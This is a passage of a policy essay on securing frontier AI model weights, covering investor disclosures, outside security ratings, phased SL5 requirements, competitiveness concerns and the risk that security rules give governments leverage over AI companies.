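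Warnings also don't seem to scare investors away. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. An outside auditor's public rating of each company's security would be more useful, provided it left out details that help a thief. Investors and customers could then compare companies, and a low rating might embarrass a company into improving.

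### Slower companies and stronger governments

Strict national rules could slow a whole country's industry. Mitch and colleagues note that Chinese developers may not face similar standards, so they could gain while American companies waited for approvals. This objection is strongest against measures that greatly slow research and protect something a rival could soon discover or distil for itself, and much weaker against hardware login keys, outside tests or limits on who can copy the weights, which take little time.

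A government could also bring in the rules gradually. It might require the cheap measures at once, ask companies to prepare for SL5, and require SL5 only when a model passes an agreed test. Companies would argue about the test, since the company whose model was closest to passing would lose the most. The test would be easier to agree on before anybody knew which company that was.

Greater security can also give the state more control over AI companies. A government that grants clearances can influence whom a company employs, and a regulator that can suspend a company can threaten to do so for political ends. Basu calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman", so the company would have reason to worry if it needed the Trump administration's approval to hire researchers or enter its own data centre.

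Courts, fixed criteria and an independent regulator would reduce this danger, as would keeping security inspectors separate from the agencies that want to use the models. Government-owned facilities need further limits. Good confidential computing could let a company keep the government from reading the weights in these facilities, but the government would still control physical access and the power supply.
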